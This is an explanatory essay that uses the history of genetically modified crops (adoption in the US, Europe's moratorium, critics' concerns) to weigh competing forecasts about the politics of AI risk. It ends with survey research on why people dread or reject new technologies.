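# Will the politics of AI risk follow the course of the genetically modified crops controversy?

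## What happened to genetically modified crops

A genetically modified (GM) crop is one whose DNA breeders have altered by genetic engineering, usually so that it survives a weedkiller or resists insects. Farmers began planting GM crops on a large scale in 1996. By 2001, GM varieties covered about two-thirds of American soybean land. In Europe, supermarkets had by then dropped GM ingredients from their own products, and governments had stopped approving new GM varieties. Since 2017, several writers have used this history to forecast the politics of artificial intelligence (AI). Their forecasts disagree, partly because what happened to GM crops depended on the country and the crop, and the same techniques met hardly any resistance in medicine.

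### How the crops work

The US National Academies' *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016) defines genetic engineering as introducing or changing DNA, RNA or proteins in an organism to give it a new trait or change how an existing trait is expressed. Conventional breeders cross plants and keep the best offspring, so they work mostly with genes that the plant and its near relatives already carry. Genetic engineers can take a gene from an unrelated organism. Both traits that dominate the market came from bacteria.

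Herbicide tolerance lets a farmer spray a whole field after the crop has come up and kill only the weeds. Glyphosate, which Monsanto sold as Roundup, kills plants by blocking an enzyme they need to make certain amino acids. Glyphosate-tolerant crops carry a bacterial version of the enzyme, which glyphosate does not block. Other varieties tolerate other herbicides, such as glufosinate and dicamba.

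Insect resistance usually comes from *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt), a soil bacterium whose proteins poison particular groups of insects. A plant with the right Bt gene makes the protein in its own tissues, so the farmer needs to spray less. Until 2003 Bt maize (corn, in American usage) protected only against the European corn borer, a moth whose caterpillars tunnel through the stalk. Later varieties also work against rootworm and earworm. Seed companies now commonly sell "stacked" seed, which has both herbicide tolerance and insect resistance.

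Engineers have produced plants with other traits, such as resistance to viruses or drought and a higher vitamin content, but these occupy little land. Four species account for nearly all of the planted area. Soybeans made up 49% of the world's GM crop area in 2025, maize 35%, cotton 10% and rapeseed 5%, according to *世界の遺伝子組換え農作物栽培状況（2025年）*, a summary by Japan's agriculture ministry (MAFF). Most of the harvest becomes animal feed, oil, starch, syrup or fibre, so shoppers seldom see GM crops in a recognisable form.

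### From gene splicing to the European halt

Scientists worried about genetic engineering before anyone had a product to sell. The history in *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us* (Mohorčich, 2018), written for the think tank Sentience Institute, starts with the biochemist Paul Berg, who joined the DNA of two viruses in 1972. He planned to put the hybrid into the gut bacterium *E. coli* but held back for fear that the altered bacterium might spread to people. In 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen spliced foreign genes into *E. coli*, including some from a toad. Two years later Berg organised a meeting at Asilomar in California, where about 140 scientists, lawyers and doctors drew up voluntary guidelines for such experiments.

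Genetically engineered medicine reached the market before genetically modified (GM) crops did. Boyer founded Genentech in 1976, and its scientists put genes for insulin production into bacteria. American regulators approved the resulting drug in 1982. The first commercial GM crop was a virus-resistant tobacco that Chinese farmers planted in 1992. China gave it up between 1995 and 1997 because cigarette manufacturers, mostly American, feared that smokers would refuse it.

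The first GM food on general sale was the Flavr Savr tomato, which the Californian firm Calgene launched in May 1994. An added gene slowed the breakdown of pectin, so the fruit kept longer. Calgene disclosed the modification on the packaging, put explanatory brochures in shops and printed a telephone number for questions. Customers bought the tomatoes despite protests from early campaigners, but the product failed without ever making a profit because Calgene's staff, though expert in genetics, knew very little about packing fruit into trucks. Mohorčich reports that public support for the technology in the United States was still as high as 73% in 1995.

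American farmers planted GM soybeans, maize and cotton commercially from 1996, and late that year the annual shipment of American soya to Europe included Monsanto's herbicide-tolerant beans. European buyers could not easily have ordered it without them. American regulators treat an approved GM crop as substantially equivalent to the ordinary kind, so the grain trade does not keep the two apart, as the Congressional Research Service's *Agricultural Biotechnology* explains. In February 1997 Scottish researchers announced the cloned sheep Dolly. Bauer and Gaskell, who led a research project on biotechnology and public opinion across Europe and North America, call this period a watershed in *Researching the public sphere of biotechnology*. Neither the soya nor the sheep had hurt anybody, and Bauer and Gaskell think the two events might have faded quickly at another time. They became significant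 because public concern had been building slowly since the early 1970s.

Opinion then moved fast in some countries and barely at all in others. Between 1996 and 1999, in survey figures that Mohorčich reproduces, opposition to GM food rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 51% to 81% in Greece, but only from 22% to 25% in the Netherlands. Retailers across the continent renounced GM ingredients, and at the end of the decade the European Union (EU) entered a de facto moratorium, in which authorities stopped deciding on approvals without any law ordering a halt. The EU restarted the process after adopting new labelling and traceability rules in 2003, but only one more GM crop won permission for cultivation, a starch potato called Amflora, in 2010. Its maker withdrew it before an EU court annulled the approval in 2013.

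The rules changed again on 17 June 2026, when the European Parliament adopted a lighter regime for some gene-edited plants, those with small, targeted changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) describes the measure, Regulation (EU) 2026/1388, as the end of a long and complex process. The regulation does little for the crops that caused the controversy. According to the European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026), plants with more extensive changes stay under the existing GM rules, and at Parliament's request, no plant engineered to tolerate herbicides or produce an insecticide can qualify for the lighter regime.

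### Four outcomes

In the United States, adoption became nearly universal for the genetically modified crops that went ahead. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) has tracked adoption since the 1990s, and the table draws on its *Adoption of Genetically Engineered Crops in the United States*.

| Share of US acres | 1997 | 2000 or 2001 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbicide-tolerant soybeans | 17% | 68% (2001) | 96% |
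| Herbicide-tolerant cotton | about 10% | 56% (2001) | 93% |
| Bt maize | about 8% | 19% (2000) | 87% |
| Bt cotton | 15% | 37% (2001) | 91% |

GM varieties reached 94% of US soybean acreage in 2014, and their share has hardly moved since. USDA's newest survey, *Corn planted acreage down 3% from 2025, soybean acreage up 5%* (2026), puts it at 95%, and reports GM varieties of any kind on 92% of maize acres and 94% of upland cotton acres. At these levels, nearly every grower who wants GM varieties already plants them.

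The American success was narrower than such percentages suggest, however. When Mohorčich wrote in 2018, American farmers were not growing GM wheat or rice, although developers had tested both successfully. A GM potato reached the market but failed because restaurant chains and caterers told farmers they feared a campaign against their french fries. Crops that go to mills and feedlots succeeded, unlike most crops that people eat whole. So GM crops met some resistance in the United States as well, but it worked through nervous corporate buyers and did not change the law.

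European farmers grow almost no genetically modified (GM) crops. In *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual*, a USDA report from Madrid, Guerrero (2025) expected Spain to plant almost 70,000 hectares of GM maize in 2025, about 95% of the EU total, with Portugal growing the rest. The EU total would be roughly 74,000 hectares, whereas American farmers planted some 68 million hectares of GM maize and soybeans in 2026, about nine hundred times as much. The only variety EU law allows farmers to grow is MON810, a Bt maize that Spanish farmers have grown since 1998 and that Guerrero calls obsolete. ISAAA, a non-profit that promotes crop biotechnology, cited a USDA report that 19 member states had banned MON810 in all or part of their territory by 2020.

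Yet Europe's livestock eat GM crops. The European Commission's *Genetically modified commodities in the EU* (2016) estimated that the Union was importing more than 30 million tonnes of GM soya a year, around 85% of its soya imports. The figure is rough because customs records do not separate GM from conventional beans, so the estimate assumes that each exporting country's shipments matched the GM share of its fields. The Union clearly depended on imports, since European farms then met only 3% of its need for soya and soymeal. Ten years later, the main suppliers are still Brazil, Argentina and the United States, which all grow GM crops on a large scale. The Commission also continues to permit new imports. In December 2025 it authorised another GM maize for food and feed and renewed three older authorisations (European Commission, *Commission authorises and renews use of four safe genetically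 modified crops*, 2025).

Labelling rules explain much of this split. The EU requires a label on food that contains GM ingredients, but not on meat, milk or eggs from animals that ate GM feed. Guerrero reports that most Spanish food manufacturers removed GM ingredients to avoid the label. The European restriction therefore affects which crops farmers grow and which ingredients supermarket food contains, but not the feed trade, where a cut-off would have raised the price of meat.

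Developing countries now plant more GM crops than rich countries do. The ISAAA's *Developing Nations Drive Global GM Crop Growth* (2026) reports that 26 developing nations had 57% of the world's GM area in 2024, while five industrialised ones had 43%. Growth is also fastest in developing countries. AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data* reports a record 216 million hectares worldwide in 2025, with Brazil at 70 million, China up 79% in a year and Ghana planting a GM cowpea for the first time. Other developing countries refused GM crops, or accepted one and blocked another. Peru has barred GM planting until 2035, and India, a major grower of GM cotton, halted a GM aubergine in 2010. Europe's example contributed to the refusals. Mohorčich writes that poor countries dependent on farm exports worried that European buyers would reject anything they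 regarded as contaminated, and that others reasoned that if Europeans thought the food unsafe, there must be something wrong with it.

Genetic modification in medicine met no comparable opposition. Modified yeast and *E. coli* now make most of the world's insulin, and no campaign tries to stop Europeans with diabetes from injecting it. Mohorčich finds that support for medical biotechnology is consistently higher than support for food biotechnology. Drugs differ from crops in several ways at once, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. The patient knows what the insulin is for, a doctor prescribes it, and the modified microbes stay in a steel tank instead of growing in a field next to someone else's. But the comparison rules out the simplest explanation of the European reaction, that people objected to gene splicing itself.

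### What the opponents feared, and what came of it

Opponents of GM crops worried mainly that the food might be unsafe, that engineered genes would escape into other plants, that farmers would come to rely too heavily on weedkillers, and that a few corporations would control the world's seed. Many also believed that communities and shoppers should have a say in what they grow and eat, even if tests showed the crops were safe.

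Food safety, the concern that reached every shopper, has the weakest evidence behind it. Critics feared that a new protein might be toxic or cause allergies, or that harm would appear only after many years. In *Biosafety and Ecological Assessment of Genetically Engineered and Edited Crops*, Wei and Stewart (2023) repeat the National Academies committee's conclusion that there was no substantiated evidence that foods from GM crops were less safe than other foods. The EU's food safety authority concluded the same about the four crops that the Commission cleared in December 2025.

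Engineered genes do spread to other plants through pollen and seed, a process called gene flow, but the two sides disagree about how much damage this has done. *Benefits, concerns, and sustainable alternatives to genetically modified crops*, a review published in December 2025, makes the critics' case. It cites research on GM rice crossing with wild and weedy rice, which could produce weeds that resist herbicides or outcompete their neighbours, and warns that such crossing makes wild plants less useful as a source of genes for future breeding. Much of this describes possible harm. The National Academies' committee accepted that gene flow had occurred but found no case in which gene flow from a GM crop to a wild relative had demonstrably harmed the environment. The commercial damage is better documented. In 2000 StarLink, a GM maize that American regulators had approved only as animal feed,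 was found in taco shells, which led to a large recall. Nobody showed that it had made people ill, but the episode proved that the grain trade could not keep an unapproved variety out of food, much as the critics had said.

The warning about herbicides has held up best. When farmers spray the same chemical on the same fields year after year, only the few weeds that can survive it set seed. USDA (2019) reported that resistance to glyphosate was continuing to develop and spread, and that this was one reason planting of herbicide-tolerant crops had levelled off. Seed companies responded with crops that tolerate additional weedkillers, an escalation that critics had predicted. Wei and Stewart, who are not hostile to the technology, also list secondary insect pests among the predicted risks that came true. The plant's own toxin does not kill these species, and they multiply once farmers spray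 less insecticide.

Defenders of the crops, however, can point to Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim's meta-analysis of 147 studies. *Diffusion of genetically modified crop technology*, a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, gives its average results as yields about a fifth higher, pesticide use 37% lower and farm profits more than two-thirds higher. The pesticide savings were larger for insect-resistant crops than for herbicide-tolerant ones, so someone who praised Bt cotton and someone who complained about the weedkiller glyphosate could both have been right.

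Critics were right that corporate control would grow. Large companies absorbed most of the small firms that had pioneered the technology. Monsanto bought Calgene in May 1997, three years after the Flavr Savr went on sale, and the German company Bayer bought Monsanto in 2018. Patents also gave companies a control over farmers that ordinary seed does not. In 2013 the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that a farmer who grew new crops from the offspring of Monsanto's patented soybeans had infringed the patent. It is harder to say how much of the concentration GM technology caused, because seed and chemical companies had other reasons to merge. Judging by the profit figures, many farmers seem to have thought the trade-off worthwhile. Corporate control remains a concern in the EU, whose 2026 reform allows patents on gene-edited plants but adds safeguards meant to keep seed affordable and available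 to farmers.

AI risk politics is the public and legislative conflict over what harms AI may do and what to do about them. In late 2026 it consists of several disputes that share some participants. Residents and local officials fight developers over data centres. Workers and unions argue with employers about jobs, and parents argue with schools and technology companies about what children should use. Researchers, campaign groups and legislators disagree about whether frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) could help people build weapons or escape human control, and whether governments should license it, inspect it or pause its development. The companies that build these models lobby on the resulting bills in Washington, Brussels and the American state capitals, and national governments negotiate common rules. Some of the gravest warnings come from the companies'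 own executives and researchers, whose position resembles Berg's in the early 1970s more than Monsanto's in 1996.

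## Three forecasts for AI drawn from the crops case

People who compare AI with GM crops have made three different forecasts. Some expect a frightened public to stifle a valuable technology. Campaigners who want AI development to slow down hope to do to AI what European activists did to GM crops. Others expect the protests to fade and AI to end up everywhere, as GM maize did in the United States. Each forecast fits part of the GM record and concerns a different part of AI.

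### A public that stifles a useful technology

*AI in the UK*, a House of Lords committee report published in April 2018, recorded fears that the public would stifle AI. AI researchers and developers had told the committee that Hollywood and sensational reporting gave people too negative a view of their work. Some witnesses, including University College London and the Royal Academy of Engineering, feared that AI would meet the kind of hostility that GM crops had met.

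That hostility arose, the committee thought, because companies and researchers had struggled to explain how GM crops would benefit individual consumers, especially in rich countries, and people came to believe that large corporations would take most of the gains. The committee thought AI could provoke the same reaction, because consumers don't see many of the savings it brings. It wanted businesses to pass the gains on as new products and cheaper services that customers could clearly connect with AI.

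That September the physicist Jim Al-Khalili, the incoming president of the British Science Association, gave the same warning. City AM's *Top scientist warns that artificial intelligence could suffer a 'backlash'* reports that he feared a reaction "potentially similar to the one we had with GM". He wanted more transparency, and worried that political leaders would lose interest in AI if the public did. *Why a Top Scientist Thinks AI Could Face a Massive Public Backlash* (Laursen, 2018) covered the story in the American business magazine Fortune.

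In the abstract of *Genetically Modified Organisms: A Precautionary Tale for AI Governance*, Andrew Grotto describes a new technology without naming it, and a reader who hadn't seen the title could easily think he meant AI. He writes that American public money and mostly American companies produced the technology, and that most scientists and policy elites consider its products safe, while a few commentators warn that careless or malicious use could cause a planet-wide catastrophe. He adds that science fiction writers had made it a villain long before it reached the market.

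These writers treat Europe's experience as the outcome of the GM controversy. *Prospects for Transatlantic Cooperation in Biotech Policy* (2022), from the Washington think tank ITIF, gives the starkest version. It argues that European rules were so burdensome that crop biotechnology collapsed on the continent that had helped to invent it. Permits for field trials became almost impossible to get, academic laboratories gave up, and companies moved most of their operations to the Americas. Yet even in ITIF's account, Europe went on using GM crops, and was the world's largest importer of GM commodities until China overtook it. The equivalent for AI would be a country that drives out its developers but goes on using models built elsewhere.

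The forecast assumes that the technology is safe and valuable enough that refusing it is a loss. That assumption has held up well for approved GM foods, but it is much less secure for frontier AI, whose own developers warn of its dangers. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) argues that the companies gain from public fear, because it draws attention away from harms AI is already doing and gives them more influence over regulation. Such a motive is hard to prove, but the accusation would have made no sense against Monsanto, which had no reason to want Europeans to fear its soya.

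The forecast also assumes that people refused GM crops because companies and scientists handled them badly, and that better handling would have won them over. Part of this assumption has already been tested with AI. The Lords committee worried that the benefits would stay hidden, but people use chatbots directly, and hostility has grown anyway. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) reports that a Florida property executive was booed after calling AI the next Industrial Revolution in a speech to graduating students. Axios lists worries about jobs, electricity bills, the environment and the further enrichment of the wealthy, none of which are resolved by making chatbots useful.

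Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, says in The Atlantic's *The AI Backlash Could Get Very Ugly* (2026) that many Americans doubt they will be among AI's winners, based on the past twenty years of technology. If he is right, they have judged who gains from AI, and a better advertising campaign will not change their minds. Some of the Lords' witnesses made a similar point in 2018. They warned against building trust in all uses of AI, because some would not deserve it. The historian David Edgerton thought Parliament should give people choices instead of urging them to embrace change "dictated from above".

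### Protesters who stop a profitable one

In 2023 groups such as PauseAI and the Campaign for AI Safety began public protests against catastrophic risks from AI. They wanted a moratorium on models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Sympathisers found a precedent in Europe's de facto moratorium on GM crops at the end of the 1990s. They treat that moratorium as the outcome of the GM controversy and count it as a success for protest, whether or not the protesters were right about the crops.

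GM crops suited the purpose better than most technologies would have. The business was growing very fast, from roughly $75 million in world seed sales in 1995 to $2.3 billion in 1999, and rich companies backed it. Campaigners had no GM disaster to point to. They didn't need huge crowds either. The movement seems never to have put tens of thousands of people on the streets, but activists dressed as superheroes got plenty of coverage when they occupied Monsanto's headquarters.

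In 2023 there were reasons to think AI protesters could do as well as the crops protesters had. In a YouGov poll, more than 60% of Americans supported a six-month pause in some kinds of AI development. A small demonstration in London that May, when OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman came to speak, was reported well beyond Britain. Newspapers had seldom written about AI as a threat to human survival, so protesters had room to change the coverage. The biotechnology lobby had also been powerful, but Monsanto lost despite spending $5 million on one European advertising campaign in 1998.

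The doubts were at least as substantial. Green parties sat in the French and German governments when those countries turned against GM crops, whereas no governing party in 2023 wanted a pause in AI. European campaigners had pressed supermarkets, which could change their ingredients and keep trading. AI companies were harder to pressure. OpenAI had lost about $540 million in 2022 and gave much of its product away, so a boycott would not have cost it much revenue. Strict European governments had been able to block approvals for the whole EU, and their national bans led to stricter common rules. Few expected American states to have the same influence, since a developer that disliked California's rules could move to Texas. AI also matters far more to the rivalry between great powers than maize did.

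Some of these doubts are now out of date, because American states have built on each other's laws. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *How Wide is the Atlantic* (2026) describes how California required transparency from frontier developers, New York added incident reporting, and Illinois became the first state to demand independent safety audits. They did so despite an executive order from President Trump that sought to override state AI laws and cut funding to states that resisted. This looks like the European ratchet. But these laws only require developers to disclose information, report incidents or undergo audits, and none of them stops anyone from training a model. Whether a state could enforce an outright halt remains untested.

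There is now a consumer campaign too, a boycott movement called QuitGPT, which Marcus points to in *The growing AI backlash*. He also says that frustration with AI is splitting both American parties. Politicians have begun to use the protesters' language. In January 2026 a member of the House of Lords urged British ministers to protect humanity from the risks of superintelligence, "including extinction", and thought there might be only about five years to do it (the debate is in Westminster Brief). But a peer making a speech has much less power than a Green environment minister with a vote in Brussels.

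Lobbying spending also gives protesters reason for hope less clearly than it did in 2023, when it could still be argued that AI companies were not outspending the old biotechnology lobby. That lobby spent more than $140 million in the United States between 1998 and 2003. American technology lobbying came to $957 million in 2023 alone, though only part of that concerned AI.

The restraint forecast depends mainly on whether protest caused the moratorium. The moratorium followed the protests, but it also followed mad cow disease, the arrival of unlabelled soya and the birth of Dolly the sheep, and several governments had already been uneasy about GM crops. Nobody knows how likely a moratorium would have been without the campaigners, so the fact that it happened doesn't show that they made it certain, or even much more likely.

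### Opposition that tails off

Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who founded an organisation to fight political deepfakes, made the opposite forecast about AI-generated text in GeekWire in 2026. By then, Wikipedia's volunteer editors had banned the use of language models to write or rewrite articles, the research firm Gartner had reported that 53% of American consumers distrusted AI-powered search results, and writers on the newsletter platform Substack were displaying "Made by Humans" badges. Etzioni says the researchers who warned in 2017 of a "GM-style backlash" had the analogy half right. He thinks they noticed the early outcry over GM crops but missed how quietly the controversy ended.

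He has in mind a controversy that began with the word "Frankenfood" and has ended with nearly all American soybeans being GM. Paul Lewis, an English professor, coined the word in a 1992 letter to The New York Times, and Greenpeace later built a campaign around it. He gives three reasons why the crops won, and thinks each applies to AI text. First, nobody can tell whether the syrup in a soft drink came from GM maize, and many readers can't tell a competent machine draft from a competent human one. Second, GM seed paid for itself, and AI text costs almost nothing to produce. Third, people who still object to GM food can buy products verified by voluntary schemes such as the Non-GMO Project, which covers at least 50,000 products, and human-written badges could serve a similar minority online.

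*Dream machine* (2026) supports this view, arguing that a vocal minority of artists, writers and heavy internet users makes most of the complaints while a silent majority takes up the technology. It cites the Stanford AI Index, in which 55% of people across 26 countries saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products, up from 52% in 2022. That rise is small, and the figures predate the angrier mood of 2026. Using AI does not always reassure people either, since YouGov found in 2023 that people who used AI tools more often were also more worried about AI.

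The most important of Etzioni's three reasons is that people cannot tell the difference. Low cost alone did not protect the American GM potato when restaurant chains grew nervous about it. GM crops used in syrup and animal feed survived partly because shoppers never had to confront them directly. Text edited by AI can go unnoticed in the same way, but people will notice a data centre on their street or the loss of their job. Loss of human control over AI does not become less likely when shoppers stop thinking about it. Etzioni writes only about text, and extending his forecast to AI in general removes the premise that makes it plausible.

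His European evidence also supports him only in part. He notes that concern about GM food in Europe fell steeply between 2005 and 2019, and takes this as the same pattern at a slower pace, but the restrictions stayed after Europeans lost interest. He also says that campaigners had not warned about the problems that did materialise, among them the concentration of the seed market and the overuse of herbicides. This claim is weaker still, because opponents had warned about both.

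Even in America, opposition may have faded for another reason. Etzioni regards the federal labelling rule, which took effect in January 2022, as redundant by the time it arrived. *The Lasting Impact of the GMO Debate*, a food writer's recollection, dates the start of the decline in public interest to the summer of 2016, just after Congress passed the labelling law, though the writer has lately felt "back where I started". People may already have been bored, but some may have stopped pressing the issue because they had won something. If so, a legislature that waits for AI opposition to fade on its own could wait a long time.

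### Arguing from one case

All of these forecasters chose GM crops after the outcome was known. If the crops had been accepted as readily as engineered insulin, hardly anyone would ask whether AI will follow them. Technologies that met minor opposition and then spread are not memorable precedents, so the choice of case exaggerates how often such fights break out. Hindsight also creates a bias in the other direction, because people tend to assume that a technology abandoned early would never have worked, and so they overlook cases of successful restraint.

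Researchers who compare AI with nuclear technology face similar problems. Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 such works in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. Some of the researchers concede that history offers no direct counterfactuals, that they are reasoning from a single case, and that the surviving record may be biased. Hatz still defends the practice, because a precedent can supply concepts, show what is unlikely to work, or make a bold proposal thinkable even if the two technologies are not closely alike.

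The GM case can refute claims that something is impossible, since that takes only one example. Europe's moratorium shows that democracies sometimes halt a profitable technology, and the adoption of GM soybeans in the United States shows that a loud campaign can fail. But the GM case is not enough to show that either outcome is likely for AI. That would require knowing how often each occurs among technologies that resemble AI in the ways that matter.

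The variety of outcomes within the case makes forecasts from it less reliable, because a forecaster can pick whichever outcome suits. It is more useful to someone looking for causes, who can at least ask why the outcomes differed. The Sentience Institute's history of GM foods takes this second approach. It draws lessons for meat grown from cells, and covers the differences between the two cases as well as the similarities. The lessons are mainly for people promoting new technologies, and to a lesser extent for people opposing them.

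*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* argues that public debate and legislation both use "AI" so loosely that they treat very different systems as one. The three forecasts have the same problem, since the Lords' witnesses were worried about useful software in general, the protesters of 2023 about the training of frontier models, and Etzioni about machine-written prose. All three could turn out to be right, because hospitals might shun good diagnostic software and governments might halt the largest training runs while machine-written text filled the web.

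### Other cases, other forecasts

A forecaster who starts from nuclear power will focus on accidents. Three Mile Island led to large protests in 1979, and *Exploring the Precautionary Principle in AI Development*, a post on an online forum, observes that Chernobyl and Fukushima heavily shaped how people see the industry. GM crops had no accident of that kind. If AI follows nuclear power, its politics might stay fairly calm until a serious accident and then change quickly. The result would still vary by country. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, while France gets most of its electricity from nuclear power.

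Nuclear power also suggests that strict regulation and a working industry can coexist. Hatz finds the research on domestic safety rules rather optimistic about this. Some proposals would require AI developers to prove in advance that certain risks stay below a set threshold, as nuclear operators must. Others would create a single outside regulator, or make operators liable up to a limit, backed by insurance or a government guarantee. A forecast based on nuclear weapons gives ordinary citizens almost no role, and the outcome depends on whether rival governments trust each other enough to accept limits.

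The third precedent predates GM crops but involves the same science. In 1976 Harvard planned a special laboratory for recombinant DNA, the gene-splicing technique that scientists had discussed at Asilomar the year before. Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called hearings to question the university's scientists. He had been making references to Frankenstein, and GBH's *Fifty years later Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026) quotes his defence of them: "This is a deadly serious matter." A protester's sign read "No recombination without representation!", according to Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI*. In July the council imposed a moratorium on certain experiments, according to Gizmodo.

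The city's response sets the episode apart from Europe's later dispute over crops. The city asked a group of ordinary residents, the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, to weigh the risks and benefits. It then passed what Cambridge Day calls the first local ordinance in the country on genetic experiments. Biotechnology companies later crowded into the city's Kendall Square.

Michael John Gorman, who directs the MIT Museum, wants to use this as a model for AI. MIT STS Program's *Michael John Gorman Publishes Op-Ed in the Observer* (2026) excerpts his argument that people come to trust a technology when they have helped write its rules. MIT News quotes him on "a third path" between reckless acceleration and fearful prohibition. If AI followed this precedent, early and strict local rules would help the industry flourish, which none of the GM forecasts predicts.

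However, the Cambridge case has the same weakness as the GM one, because its admirers also judge it knowing how it ended. The Metropole's *David Clem* (2023) describes the councillor who asked the scientists why common sense did not tell them to do such work where fewer people lived. At the time, the dispute supported forecasts that science would leave the cities, but after Kendall Square succeeded, people drew the opposite lesson. The square is also next to MIT, so companies might have come without the ordinance. Gorman himself accepts that recombinant DNA was confined to a handful of laboratories in 1976, whereas AI is already in clinics, courts and classrooms.

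### What would tell the forecasts apart

Both forecasts predict new restrictions on AI, so restrictions alone would not show whether the public was stifling a useful technology or restraining a dangerous one. The forecasts differ on whether anything of value would be lost, and evidence on that would have to come from places that went ahead with AI. If those places gained a great deal and the feared harms did not appear, the restrictions would resemble those in ITIF's account of European crop science. The protesters would have the better case if the harms did appear there.

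The two forecasts also differ on what drives opposition. If bad handling is to blame, opposition should fall where companies visibly share the gains, such as a town where a data centre cuts electricity bills. If organisation matters more, restrictions should appear where campaigners have allies in office and a decision they can block, even where opinion is no more hostile than elsewhere.

Restraint would clearly have succeeded if a law or campaign led a frontier developer to cancel a model or delay it for a long time. More disclosure laws would not count. If another company trained a similar model abroad within a few months, campaigners would have shifted the work abroad without restraining the technology.

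Etzioni has offered a test of the forecast that opposition will fade. He expects people to answer Gartner's question more favourably in five years, and Wikipedia to widen its exceptions for translation and basic copyediting. A harder test would be to ask people who cannot overlook AI, such as residents near data centres and workers whose jobs it has changed. If their opposition also faded, the forecast would hold for much more than text. Researchers would need to track the law separately from opinion, because Europe's restriction on GM crops outlasted much of the concern.

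## Why people object: dread, unfamiliarity and missing benefits

Whether opponents of AI will behave like opponents of GM crops depends partly on why they object. Researchers have offered three explanations for the rejection of GM food: people may have dreaded a hazard they did not understand, seen no benefit to themselves, or thought the food was wrong whatever its effects. Dread of something unfamiliar might fade with use, and a company can supply a missing benefit, but neither change would satisfy someone who objects on principle.

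### Dread and the unknown

In the 1970s the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and their colleagues asked people to rate 30 activities and technologies on nine characteristics. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* lists them: whether people took the risk voluntarily, how soon harm would appear, how well scientists understood the risk, how well the people exposed understood it, and how much control people had over it. The other four were how new the risk was, whether it killed people one at a time or in large numbers, whether it was an everyday worry or caused dread, and how severe the consequences would be.

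Many of these ratings were correlated, and the researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method for grouping related measures, to reduce most of them to two factors. A hazard scores high on "dread risk" if people see it as uncontrollable, catastrophic and imposed on them, and high on "unknown risk" if it seems new, slow to show its effects and poorly understood. Slovic brought this approach to a wide scientific audience in *Perception of risk* (1987), where he argued that well-meant policies may fail if officials don't know how people think about hazards. Nuclear power scored at or near the worst end of every scale. X-rays also expose people to radiation, but raters considered them more familiar and more voluntary, and dreaded them much less.

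By 1985, Slovic had found that people rated DNA technology high on unknown risk and moderately high on dread, according to *GM foods and the misperception of risk perception* (Gaskell, Allum and colleagues, 2004). GM soya reached European ports eleven years later, so later campaigners did not create the unease from nothing. But the raters were judging DNA technology as a whole, so nobody could have predicted from their scores that Europeans would accept engineered insulin and reject engineered food.

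Some people who supported GM food also dreaded it. *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union* (Gaskell, 2000) reports that 84% of opponents in a 1999 survey of Europeans agreed with the statement "I dread the idea of GM food". So did 41% of those who supported GM food despite seeing risks in it, and 31% of those who supported it and saw none. It is also hard to tell whether dread led to opposition or followed from it. In his later work on the "affect heuristic", Slovic argued that people often decide whether they like something and then judge its risks to match. Someone who had already turned against GM food would readily agree that they dreaded it.

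Nobody seems to have rated AI on the original nine characteristics alongside nuclear power and X-rays, so we can only guess where it would fall on Slovic's map. Two large surveys, however, did test whether people who find AI dangerous or unpredictable also want it restrained.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. In a conjoint experiment, respondents compared pairs of invented proposals for governing AI, with the features varied to show which ones swayed the choice. Each proposal put safety or innovation first, gave authority to governments or companies, and worked nationally or internationally. People chose safety-first proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation-first ones, about four times the gap on either of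 the other features. Chinese respondents also leaned towards safety, but not by a statistically significant margin. The preference for safety was strongest among people who thought AI risky, expected it to affect them personally, or found its effects on society unpredictable, which is close to what Slovic meant by unknown risk.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used a survey of 1,099 American adults from the summer of 2023. The survey measured perceived risk by asking whether AI was likely to cause human extinction and whether it might harm the respondent, other Americans or future generations. It also asked about slowing AI development and about banning some advanced systems, including any smarter than humans. Perceived risk predicted support for both measures much more strongly than any other factor in the analysis. People one standard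 deviation higher on perceived risk were about half a standard deviation higher in support for slowing AI and nearly 0.6 higher in support for bans, after adjusting for demographics and for trust in governments, companies and AI itself.

These results fit Slovic's account but don't establish it. Respondents gave their views on risk and policy in the same sitting, so a general dislike of AI could have produced both answers. Clearer Thinking, a group that publishes research on reasoning, asked about 16 worries, from job losses to plagiarism, and found one dominant factor behind them. People who had one worry tended to have the rest, as they would if they were expressing an overall attitude. Neither Bullock and colleagues nor Lundgren and Tallberg included perceived benefits among their explanations, so their surveys can't show that risk matters more than benefit.

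So far, the prospect of human extinction has not been the most powerful argument against AI, though it ought to be if dread drove opinion. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children moved people most, and messages about extinction moved them least. Perhaps people cannot picture an event with no precedent, or think they could do nothing about it. Warnings about extinction do not seem to distract people from other problems, however. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that people who had read apocalyptic warnings remained alert to the harms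 AI does now (University of Zurich, 2025).

### Food that nobody had asked for

George Gaskell, a social psychologist at the London School of Economics, and his colleagues doubted that fear explained why Europeans rejected GM food. In group discussions that the researchers held in ten European countries, participants wondered why anyone would alter food that was already wholesome and plentiful. They rarely talked about risk in terms of probability. Governments and companies, however, had assumed that everyone could see the benefits and that the public had exaggerated the risks, so they tried to correct people's estimates of risk.

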